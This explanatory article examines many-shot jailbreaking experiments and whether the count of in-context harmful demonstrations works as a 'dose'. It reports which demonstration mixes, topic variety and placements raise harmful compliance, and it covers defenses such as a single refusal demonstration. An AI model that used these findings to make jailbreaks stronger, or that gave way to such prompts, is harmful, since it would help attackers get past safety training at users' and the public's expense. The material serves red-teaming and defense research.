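# Counting in-context examples as a dose in experiments that shift a model's behavior

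## What these experiments vary and what they measure

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Each choice depends on the text so far, so researchers can change a model's behavior by changing what comes before the question, without altering the model itself. In one family of experiments, they fill the prompt with examples of bad conduct, such as questions and answers in which an assistant helps with a request it should refuse or insults the person asking. They then add a new question, check whether the model behaves the same way, and repeat with more examples, so the number of examples looks like a dose in the pharmacological sense.

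### Learning from the context window

A model's context window is the text it can draw on while it writes. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used in training. Context windows have grown quickly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model's window typically had room for 10 to 100 examples. Anthropic's current models take a million tokens, which Google's *Long context* equates with eight English novels of average length.

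A model can pick up a task from examples in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. In the usual illustration, given in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model supplies the French. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the window. Each example is called a demonstration or "shot", hence "few-shot" and "many-shot". In these experiments, a demonstration is one question-and-answer pair that shows the behavior under study, and n is the number of demonstrations before the final question.

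"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with in-context examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes a passage in which the GPT-3 team deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from training. The same uncertainty applies to demonstrations of harmful behavior.

Those demonstrations work against safety training. Developers first train a model on general text and then train it further to act as an assistant. They show it good responses to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), train it on pairs of better and worse responses (preference optimization), and reward the responses they want (reinforcement learning). This further training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a crime. An experiment on harmful demonstrations therefore usually starts from a behavior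 that is rare when the context contains no examples.

### One experiment, step by step

In a generic version, the experimenter uses the same set of final questions at every count, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the questions. The experimenter draws demonstrations at random from a separate pool and places them before the question. The model sees no demonstrations at count 0, one at count 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. Doubling covers this range with ten conditions, while testing every count would take 257. Because any one set of demonstrations may be unusual, the experimenter makes fresh draws and averages the results.

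Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, follow this plan closely. They used 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks as final questions and ran each with two random draws of demonstrations, giving 2,808 answers per condition. They varied the total number of demonstrations from 4 to 128 and cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length.

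A simpler design uses yes/no questions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether they would say a given statement related to a personality trait, such as psychopathy or narcissism. "Yes" matched the trait for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. This balance guards against mistaking a general tendency to say yes for the trait, because a model that always said yes would match the trait only half the time. Up to 128 demonstrations were enough to show the whole course of the change in behavior.

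Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, filled the entire context window with demonstrations and found that many models deteriorated near its end, so they used only the first 90% of it. The best-known study of this kind, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), used up to hundreds of demonstrations and reported that a measure of harmful behavior follows a power law in the number of demonstrations.

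### Two ways to record the response

The first measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of answers that a judge labels as showing the harmful behavior. The experimenter samples one answer to each final question, and the judge is usually another model. Definitions differ slightly between studies. Dai and Patel report a compliance rate, which is one minus the share of refusals, so a rambling and useless answer counts as compliance. Judges also make mistakes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against human labels on 320 answers. It caught about 85% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the good ones. Such a judge will tend to underestimate the rate when the behavior is common.

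Rates are easy to read, but they are poor at detecting changes when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In 2,808 samples, the experimenter will probably see none. If demonstrations make the behavior ten times as likely, the expected number is still only about three, so the experimenter could miss a large relative change.

The second measure avoids sampling. The experimenter takes a harmful answer written in advance and computes the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of this probability, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 gives an NLL of 4.6, a probability of 0.02 gives 3.9, and certainty gives 0. For an answer of many tokens, the NLL is the sum of the NLLs of the tokens, each computed given the text before it.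 Anil and colleagues average over final questions and over random draws of demonstrations:

NLL(n) = E[ −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*) ]

Here q* is the final question, a* is the harmful answer to it, and each pair qᵢ, aᵢ is one demonstration. They point out that this quantity detects changes even when a successful attack is very unlikely.

A drawback of NLL is that it measures the probability of only one wording. On the task where the model insults users, the NLLs that Anil and colleagues plot are above 100, which means the exact text has a probability below one in 10⁴³. The model may still insult users quite often using different words. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which reproduced the power-law pattern on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, treats NLL as a proxy for the behavior, which seems right. With yes/no questions, NLL comes close to measuring the behavior itself, because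 the whole behavior is a single token. Bigelow and colleagues chose their questions partly for this reason.

Probability and negative log-likelihood (NLL) diverge further when averaged over questions. If the harmful answer has probability 0.5 on each of two final questions, the mean probability is 0.5 and the mean NLL is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the mean probability is still 0.5, but the mean NLL is 2.3. A few questions where the harmful answer is very unlikely can therefore dominate an average NLL while hardly affecting the rate of harmful answers.

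Some analyses convert the rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of a behavior divided by the probability of its absence. A rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.4, while a rate of 50% has log-odds of zero. The same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. Adding one unit raises a rate of 20% to about 40%, but a rate of 1% to only 2.7%. Two models can therefore respond equally to the same demonstrations on one scale and very unequally on the other.

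### Borrowing the idea of a dose

In pharmacology, a dose is the amount of a substance someone administers, and a dose-response curve gives the size of the effect at each dose. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* separates dose from concentration, the amount measurable in the system itself. Two patients can swallow the same tablet and end up with different levels in the blood. The number of demonstrations is a dose in this sense because it measures what the experimenter put into the prompt, not how strongly the demonstrations register inside a particular model.

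Many drugs do little at low doses, then act more and more strongly, then level off. A common formula for this shape is the Hill model, which dates from 1910 and originally described how hemoglobin takes up oxygen. For a response R between 0 and 1 and a dose D, it has the form

R = Dʰ / (Dʰ + D₅₀ʰ)

where D₅₀ is the dose that produces half the maximum effect and h sets the steepness. A little algebra turns this into log-odds(R) = h (log D − log D₅₀), a straight line in the logarithm of the dose. Dai and Patel fit nearly the same thing to language models: their regression makes the log-odds of compliance a linear function of log(n + 1), with the one added so that a count of zero has a logarithm.

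Such a curve is useful because it supports statements about amounts. A pharmacologist, for example, can say that one drug needs twice the dose of another for the same effect. Most ways of manipulating a prompt don't allow such comparisons. Suppose an experimenter tells a model three stories, in which a mistake would lead to a lost sale, a lost job, or a death. Nearly everybody would rank the stakes in that order, but nothing fixes whether the step from job to death is larger than the step from sale to job. The shape of a graph of behavior against "stakes" therefore depends on how the experimenter spaces the stories along the axis. Increasingly stern instructions have the same problem, because there is no unit of sternness. The experimenter could space the versions by how much each one changes the model's behavior, but the curve would then be smooth by construction and uninformative.

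A count of in-context examples seems to avoid these problems. It has a natural zero and a unit, 64 examples are twice as many as 32, and another laboratory can use the same number. Whether it should be treated like milligrams depends on two questions.

Doubling the number of demonstrations may not double the dose, as doubling the number of identical tablets would, because demonstrations differ and it is not obvious which ones to count. Dai and Patel mixed harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request. If compliance itself produced the effect, only the total number of demonstrations should matter. On three of their four models, however, the harmful share made a clear difference at every total they tried. For two of those, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, adding benign demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones lowered compliance with harmful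 requests. Whether benign demonstrations count toward the dose also seems to depend on the model's training. In a version of the open model OLMo that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, they raised harmful compliance, but after preference optimization the effect was no longer detectable.

### Pressure and the inferred task

The other question is whether adding examples only increases the pressure on the model or also changes the task it infers. Pressure here means pushing the model toward a behavior without changing its understanding of the task. The inferred task is what the context leads the model to treat as its job, its role or the pattern to continue.

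Suppose a shop gives no refunds without a receipt. One clerk knows the rule but breaks it on a Saturday when the twentieth customer in a row demands money back. A new clerk finds a folder of twenty completed refund forms, none with a receipt attached, concludes that the shop doesn't ask for receipts, and pays out cheerfully. The first clerk gave in to pressure, while the folder changed what the second took the job to be. Refunds could rise with the number of customers in much the same way as with the number of forms, so the curve alone would not distinguish the two cases. A note on the folder saying that the forms are last year's mistakes would distinguish them, because it would stop the new clerk but have no effect on the first.

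Several researchers think in-context examples act as evidence about what the model should be doing, and the count measures how much evidence it has. In the account that Arora and colleagues develop, a model starts with some probability for each of many tasks, and every demonstration shifts probability toward the tasks that would make such an example likely. Bigelow and colleagues apply the same idea to personas. Arora and colleagues caution that formulas without this assumption fit their data about as well.

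Liu and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior in one narrow area spreads to unrelated questions. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about finance, or eight about extreme sports, in two framings. One presented them as demonstrations, with each harmful answer following its prompt. The other presented only the text of the answers, as documents to consult. With documents, fewer than 1% of the model's answers to a broad set of other questions were misaligned. With demonstrations, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and almost 32 points higher for sports. The finance pairs had no effect when they kept the question-and-answer layout but were labeled as negative examples or as other people's cases.

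Both framings used the same harmful advice and the same number of answers, so the difference between them is hard to describe as one of amount and much easier to describe as one in the task the context presented. Several other models showed no gap between the framings. Because the comparison kept the number of answers at eight, it does not show whether going from 8 demonstrations to 256 also changes the task the model infers.

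## When a count is a cardinal dose

The claim that a prompt with 64 demonstrations pushes a model twice as hard as one with 32 is about the model, and it can be false even when the count is accurate. It assumes that each demonstration adds about the same push, just as saying that twelve boxes weigh twice as much as six assumes that the boxes all weigh about the same.

### What kind of number a count is

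The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 classified scales of measurement by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order matters. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. On a ratio scale, such as mass, the zero is real and only the unit is arbitrary, so a two-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a one-kilogram bag even when both are weighed in pounds. Later writers added the absolute scale for counts, where the unit is fixed too.

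The number of demonstrations describes the prompt on an absolute scale, but it might describe how strongly they push the model only on an ordinal scale. In that case, more demonstrations mean a stronger push, but the count doesn't show how much stronger. A cardinal measure requires at least an interval scale, and saying that a dose has doubled requires a ratio scale.

Four conditions would have to hold for the count to be a cardinal measure of push. Each demonstration must add the same amount, so that the ninth adds as much as the first. Contributions must add up regardless of the demonstrations' order or what else is in the prompt. Zero demonstrations must mean zero push. And a demonstration must add the same push in different models and studies, or at least convert at a known rate.

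Equal pushes on a model's behavior need not produce equal changes in the harmful-response rate, if only because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Testing the first condition, that units are equal, therefore requires a theory of the scale on which equal pushes produce equal changes.

### A theory in which evidence adds up

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, propose such a theory. They treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of two modes, a safe one and a harmful one, and treat the demonstrations as evidence about which mode is in force. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of the harmful mode are

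L = L₀ + Σ αᵢ − Σ βⱼ − Σ γᵢₖ

L₀ is the starting point, which safety training makes strongly negative. Each harmful demonstration adds αᵢ, and each benign one, such as a refusal, subtracts βⱼ. The last term subtracts γᵢₖ for each pair of harmful demonstrations on the same topic, because they partly repeat each other.

A second equation connects the modes to behavior. The probability of a harmful answer is

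P = p_s + (p_h − p_s) / (1 + e^(−L))

where p_s is the chance of a harmful answer in the safe mode and p_h the chance in the harmful mode. These two numbers act as a floor and a ceiling.

If every harmful demonstration contributed the same α and overlaps were negligible, the count would measure evidence on a ratio scale with α as the unit, which is what the dose comparison requires. For example, with L₀ = −4 and α = 0.5, eight demonstrations would bring the two modes level, and sixteen would put the harmful mode ahead by the same amount it was behind at the start.

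Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of two modes. They recorded the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. This is compatible with the theory, but it does not show that demonstrations move the model between the clusters in equal steps. The behavioral results are a better test of that.

### Testing for equal units

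The experiments covered seven models that accept both text and images. At each count the researchers ran prohibited requests five times with different random seeds, and GPT-5 judged whether the answers were harmful. These are the text-only results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the log-odds worked out from the published rates:

| Harmful demonstrations | Harmful-response rate | Log-odds | Change from the row above |
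|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.81% | −2.11 | |
| 4 | 29.17% | −0.89 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 35.69% | −0.59 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 46.89% | −0.12 | 0.46 |

The first four demonstrations shifted the model's behavior about four times as much as the next four. If every demonstration had the same effect, the three changes would be equal.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation between runs was between 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. If the five runs are independent, the gap of 0.92 between the first two changes has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap between the second and third changes is less than two standard errors, so the apparent recovery at twelve demonstrations may be noise. The published standard deviations warrant some caution, because several are identical to the second decimal in different conditions. For example, ±2.13 is reported both for zero demonstrations and for a mixture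 of two harmful and six benign ones. But the main pattern doesn't depend on them, because the first change in log-odds is the largest in all 21 combinations of seven models and three versions of the experiment (text, images and both).

A ceiling below 100% does not explain why the steps are unequal. The table gives the log-odds of a harmful answer, and if even the harmful mode sometimes refuses, these understate movement near the top. If p_h, the harmful mode's rate of harmful answers, is 60%, the log-odds of the harmful mode change by 1.46, 0.44 and 0.89. The later steps are larger than in the table, but so is the first. The ceiling cannot be below the 46.89% that the model reached, and no higher value makes the first two steps equal. Raising the floor makes them less equal, because it stretches the bottom of the scale, where the first step lies.

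The first step may be large because the first demonstrations also show the model a format to follow. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that spread the demonstrations over the turns of a conversation. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers at rates of 11.95, 15.14, 26.03 and 34.49% after 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. The log-odds rose by 0.27 for the second demonstration, 0.34 each for the third and fourth, and 0.10 each for the next four. So the effect of an added demonstration fell even among prompts that all contained at least one.

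The researchers report good agreement with their theory. They fitted a formula in which the log-odds rise linearly with the number of harmful demonstrations, with further terms for the harmful share, the strength of the attack and the variety of topics. Its typical error on held-out conditions was 3.5 percentage points. That is respectable for prediction, but a formula can predict well on average and still be wrong about the shape of the relationship. For example, the best straight line through the four log-odds in the table gives 22% at four demonstrations, where the measured rate was 29%. Unequal units would not rule out a dose, because evidence that grows more slowly than the count could still follow a regular law. Some transformed count would then be the cardinal quantity.

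### Looking for the dose inside the model

Since behavior is several steps removed from whatever the demonstrations do to a model, some researchers have looked at the internal computation directly.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three small models learn to sort sentences into two classes with invented labels. The models use attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Certain heads look back from the new sentence to the labels of earlier sentences in the same class and copy them. Each head's total attention to matching examples was roughly fixed, so adding another matching example divides that attention further without increasing it. This lookup also depends on an early signal that some label has appeared at least twice. If no label has repeated, the heads attend to the start of the prompt and favor neither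 label.

Under such a mechanism, examples would normally have unequal effects. The first example to repeat a label switches the process on, and later examples share the existing effect. The main experiments used at most twelve examples and base models, which have had no training as assistants. Gao and Gao found that the same heads still did the look-up in a version of one model trained to follow instructions, but the task was harmless labeling. Their work therefore shows how a model's components can carry out in-context learning, but it doesn't show how a chat model responds to harmful demonstrations.

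In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question and recorded the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) at the final token. They projected these activations onto a plane chosen to separate ordinary harmful questions from ordinary benign ones. In both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the question's activations started among those of the harmful questions and ended among those of the benign ones as the number of demonstrations increased, with the intermediate counts in order between them.

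This is good ordinal evidence. The researchers also call the drift nearly linear, but steps along a straight path can differ in length. The plane captures only part of the activations.

They explain the drift by a comparison with fine-tuning. Training a model on N harmful examples shifts its weights by a sum of N small corrections, one per example. Reading the same examples in context, they argue, has a similar effect on the activations for the final question. Write dᵢ for the shift that example i would cause alone. Their formula for the shift from the whole context comes to

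ΔZ ≈ (1/N) (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)

This is an average, whereas their formula for fine-tuning has a sum. If every example causes the same shift d, the sum is Nd, which grows with the count, but the average is d whether there is one example or sixteen. If the shifts vary, the average converges as N increases, so the activations should cluster more tightly around one point without drifting. Growth with N would require the step size, which the formula treats as a constant, to increase with the number of examples. That may be what happens, but the derivation doesn't establish it. The measured drift is therefore an empirical finding that still lacks an explanation, and the theory gives no independent reason to treat the count as a cardinal measure.

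### The company a demonstration keeps

Additivity requires that a demonstration contribute the same amount whatever surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues tested mixtures of eight demonstrations, again with text prompts to GPT-5.4. Two harmful and six benign demonstrations gave a harmful-response rate of 12.17%, four and four gave 28.57%, six and two gave 34.79%, and eight harmful gave 35.69%. Each step replaces two benign demonstrations with two harmful ones, so under the additive formula without overlap, each should change the log-odds by the same amount. The measured changes were 1.06, 0.29 and 0.04.

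Comparing the mixtures with harmful demonstrations alone is just as hard to interpret. The mixture of two harmful and six benign demonstrations gave 12.17%, close to the 10.81% with no demonstrations, as if the benign ones had almost canceled the harmful ones. But the benign ones seem to have had no effect in the mixture of four and four, which gave 28.57%, close to the 29.17% with four harmful demonstrations alone.

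The conversational version allows a sharper test because it includes a condition with only two harmful demonstrations. Adding six benign demonstrations to those two lowered the rate from 15.14% to 11.55%. Adding four benign demonstrations to four harmful ones barely changed the rate, which was 26.03% without them and 26.64% with them. Under the additive theory, every benign demonstration has the same value. If the first comparison gives that value, about −0.05 in log-odds, the four-and-four mixture should have come out near 22%. A different response scale would not help much, because an effect that is clearly negative in one mixture and absent in another is not additive on any scale, unless the difference is noise. Judging by the published spreads, the difference is larger than noise would usually produce.

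Harmful demonstrations also interact with each other. With eight demonstrations, GPT-5.4's rate was 26.15% when they all came from one category of harm and 41.92% when they came from eight categories. That difference, 0.71 in log-odds, is more than twice the effect of going from four demonstrations to eight. Most of the other experiments used demonstrations from four categories, and four such demonstrations gave 29.17%. So eight demonstrations on a single topic had less effect than four on varied topics. The reversal was much larger for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 27.54% for the eight and 37.57% for the four. In cases like these the count isn't even an ordinal measure, since the prompt with twice as many demonstrations has the weaker effect.

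The theory's overlap term is meant to handle this, and it explains why variety matters. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of demonstrations. Eight demonstrations make 28 pairs, and twelve make 66. If every pair lost the same fixed amount, the losses would eventually grow faster than the gains, and adding harmful demonstrations would make harmful answers rarer. For the rate of harmful answers to keep rising, the overlap per pair has to shrink as the count goes up, and the theory doesn't specify how fast. The formula can therefore fit many curves, but the count alone no longer determines the evidence.

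### The order of the demonstrations

Shuffling a set of demonstrations doesn't change how many there are. If their number measures how strongly they shift the model's behavior, shuffling them should not change that behavior either.

Chen and colleagues provide the most striking evidence that position matters. Their proposed defense is a single demonstration in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 63.5% of test questions after many harmful demonstrations. (They give the number of demonstrations as 32 in one place and 64 in another.) The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final question. The same refusal therefore lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.2, 0.9 or 3.7, depending on its position.

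The last placement is a special case because it puts a completed refusal between the question and the answer, which could do more than add one item of evidence. However, the model's rate of needless refusals on a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous hardly moved, from 9.0 to 9.2%, which suggests that it had not simply lost track of what it was answering. The defense also kept the harmful-response rate low as the number of harmful demonstrations rose to 256. If one refusal can offset 32 harmful demonstrations and also 256, it does not cancel out a fixed number of them. Even without the last placement, moving the refusal from the start to the middle made a difference of 15 points.

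Dai and Patel found a strong recency effect too, with the demonstrations nearest the final question having the most influence. Their standard layout put all the benign demonstrations first and all the harmful ones last, so their main results describe harmful demonstrations placed where their effect was strongest.

Order also affects accuracy in ordinary tasks. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of which examples a prompt contains from the effect of their order. For each task, they built ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders and measured accuracy for each order. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 across sets. The best order for one dataset was no better than a random order on another, so there is no standard order for experimenters to adopt.

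The evidence on order is mixed. *PANDAS* (2025) reports a preliminary check on two models in which most prompts that had produced harmful answers still did so after their demonstrations were shuffled. This suggests that order often changes the strength of the effect without eliminating it, although a yes-or-no check on prompts selected because they worked would miss moderate shifts in probability. Such comparisons also need a baseline, because a model may answer the same prompt differently when run twice. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models, measures how often answers change when the order changes and subtracts how often they change when the order stays the same.

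A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally probable, as with tosses of a single coin. Bayesian reasoning about such a sequence must lead to the same conclusion whatever the order, so a model that is sensitive to order cannot be doing exact Bayesian reasoning about an exchangeable sequence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. Let it continue the sequence by itself, many times over. Its own imagined tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average it should still give heads a probability of 0.6 ten or twenty tosses later. A drift in that average means the model is changing its mind on the strength of data it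 made up. In symbols, for every k,

P(next observation | data) = P(k-th observation from now | data)

With 25 imagined tosses, most of the models stayed within the range of a true Bayesian predictor; GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 tosses, the models deviated more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The authors conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

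This result is less of a problem for measuring dose than it seems. The models date from 2023 or earlier, the data were synthetic, and a small chance of error at each step accumulates over a long continuation. The test also involves sequences that the model generates, whereas the experimenter supplies the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models' predictions can't be exactly Bayesian and ask how large the resulting errors are. They show that the average error of predictions from a single order of the examples has two parts: the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all orders, and the extra error from relying on one order. Both can be small. After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models differed from exact Bayesian ones by at most 0.02 bits. On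 a standard knowledge test with eight examples, the probability of the correct answer varied across orders with a standard deviation of 0.016, usually too little to change the model's choice.

They also traced the effect to positional encoding, which marks where each token is. When they changed the position numbers so that every example appeared to be in the same place, the variation due to order fell by a factor of about 21 on a coin-tossing task. Small models that they trained without positional encoding showed almost no such variation.

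Their result suggests averaging over many random orders to even out the effects of any one arrangement. The count might then have a stable average effect, even if no single prompt shows it. How well this carries over to harmful demonstrations is uncertain. A shift of 0.016 in probability is minor for an answer the model gives half the time, but it would more than double the rate of a behavior that starts at 1%. Even if order made no difference, the units would not be equal, because a tenth demonstration adds little after nine nearly identical ones.

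### Zero, and comparisons between models

Zero demonstrations is a true zero for the count, and it can also serve as a zero for the push from the demonstrations. But other parts of the prompt push the model too. Zhang and colleagues built the final question with the same adversarial procedure as the demonstrations, so the 10.81% at a count of zero already includes the effect of an attack. If they had asked the questions plainly, that figure would presumably have been lower, and the first four demonstrations might have appeared to have a larger or smaller effect.

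The choice of zero also affects the analysis. Dai and Patel use log(n + 1), where the 1 is a convenience that changes the relative size of the steps. On that scale, going from no demonstrations to one is the same size step as going from one to three. With log(n + 10), it would be the same size step as going from one to about two. Nothing about a prompt determines which constant is right.

Comparing models is harder still, because the choice of response scale can change which model appears more sensitive. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, eight text demonstrations raised the rate for GPT-5.4 by 25 percentage points, from 10.81%, and the rate for the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B by 27 points, from 36.99%. By that measure, the small model was slightly more sensitive. In log-odds, the increases were 1.52 for GPT-5.4 and 1.10 for Qwen3-VL-2B, which makes GPT-5.4 clearly more sensitive.

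"One demonstration" also means different things in different studies. Dai and Patel define a benign demonstration as a helpful answer to a harmless request, while Zhang and colleagues include any exchange that fits the safe mode better than the harmful one, with a refusal as their standard example. Even under a single definition, the effect can change sign between models. In Dai and Patel's tests, benign demonstrations lowered harmful compliance in two of the models (regression coefficients of about −0.2) but raised it slightly in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B (0.03). No single conversion from count to dose can hold across models when the same item pushes one toward harmful compliance and another away from it.

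Pharmacologists once had a similar problem with insulin, whose strength varied from batch to batch. They measured it in units defined by its effect on blood sugar, comparing each batch with a reference preparation. Laboratories could likewise publish a reference set of demonstrations and state how many of them match the effect of their own demonstrations in a given model. The comparison would have to cover several counts, because a single conversion factor works only if the ratio between the two sets' strengths stays constant. Even if eight demonstrations on one topic matched three or four on varied topics, eighty might not match thirty or forty.

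## The power law reported for many-shot jailbreaking

Even when demonstrations have unequal effects, their combined effect can follow a regular curve, for instance if every doubling of their number changes it by the same proportion. Anil and colleagues reported such a curve in April 2024 for a technique they called many-shot jailbreaking, and published a revised version of the paper at NeurIPS later that year. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, and theirs consisted of many demonstrations.

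### Models, tasks and rates

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. For comparison, Anil and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and the small open model Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because they could not read those models' token probabilities.

The experiments used three families of tasks. The first consisted of prohibited requests in four categories, with about 2,500 requests in each. A "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, wrote both the requests and the answers. The second consisted of yes/no questions about malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy. The third consisted of 568 harmless questions, each of which the helpful-only model answered with an insult.

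In their summary, the attack fails completely with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. These are Claude 2.0's harmful-response rates on the prohibited requests, where the published figures stop at 205 demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
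| 16 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 39.1% |

Every rate is a multiple of 1/256 before rounding, so 0.4% probably represents a single answer. The behavior was nearly absent at low counts, but "consistently" is too strong for a category that reached only 39%. Insults appeared with far fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0's rate passed 50% at about 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256. On the personality questions, all five models adopted the behavior almost every time with about 128 demonstrations.

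Another part of the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests, near the bottom of the range in the table.

### How the study averaged NLL

Because the rates barely move at low counts, Anil and colleagues based their scaling analysis on NLL.

They shuffled the question-answer pairs into a list, took a run of consecutive pairs as the prompt, and passed it through the model once. A language model predicts each token only from the preceding ones, so a single pass gives the NLL of every answer in the prompt. The first answer has no demonstrations before it, the second has one, and so on. They summed the token NLLs in each answer, moved along the list by one pair, and repeated the procedure. Then they averaged over all the answers at the same position. Neighboring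 runs share most of their pairs, so the averages at different counts use mostly the same answers. This reduces noise but, as they acknowledge, introduces some bias.

Their published code returns one value for each pair in the prompt, including the first. If they plotted these values by position, the point labeled "one shot" in their graphs measures an answer with no demonstrations before it. The difference of one example is trivial at 128 shots but matters when there are only a few.

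### The formula and its parameters

The relationship they report is

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height and α sets its steepness. Each doubling of n multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α). If K is positive, the line bends and levels off as n grows, with the NLL approaching K.

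For example, take C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0:

| Demonstrations | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 0.625 | 0.54 |

Each quadrupling of the number of demonstrations halves the NLL. The probability of the behavior rises from about 1 in 22,000 to more than 1 in 2, with nearly all of the increase coming after the fourth demonstration. A perfectly regular fall in NLL can therefore look like a threshold to someone who records how often the behavior occurs.

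If C doubles to 20, the NLL reaches 10 at 4 demonstrations instead of at 1, and 5 at 16 demonstrations instead of at 4. Any given NLL takes four times as many demonstrations. Doubling C multiplies the required count by 2^(1/α), which is 4 for an exponent of 0.5 but 1,024 for an exponent of 0.1. Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept requires exponentially more demonstrations. That is correct if "intercept" means log C, the height of the line on the logarithmic graph, because adding one to the natural logarithm of C multiplies the count by e^(1/α).

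The formula fails when there are no demonstrations. As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, so the predicted NLL is infinite and the predicted probability of a harmful answer is zero. A real model gives the answer some small probability. The no-example control therefore lies off the curve, and it cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. The line's intercept is its height at one demonstration, where log n is zero and the NLL equals C + K. Anil and colleagues say the intercept measures the "zero-shot" likelihood, meaning the likelihood with no demonstrations. Strictly, this holds only if their counts include the final pair, as their code would allow. In an appendix, they also try a formula with an extra constant that keeps the predicted NLL finite at zero demonstrations.

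When the NLL changes little, the floor and the exponent are hard to estimate separately, so a claim about the exponent depends on how well the floor is estimated. Suppose the NLL falls from 500 with one demonstration to 450 with 64. The exponent is 0.025 if the floor is zero and 0.17, almost seven times as large, if the floor is 400. Yet at 8 demonstrations, halfway along on a log scale, the two curves give 474 and 471, a difference of less than 1%.

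### What a fall in NLL measures

For a yes/no question, an NLL of 0.001 means that the model would give the other answer about once in a thousand tries, because −log p is almost equal to 1 − p when the probability p of an answer is close to 1. A straight line in this region means that the chance of the other answer shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of demonstrations doubles. For personality traits, Anil and colleagues plot NLLs from about 10 down to 0.001 or less. They describe the five models' curves as straight once there are enough demonstrations, so the law may not cover the first few.

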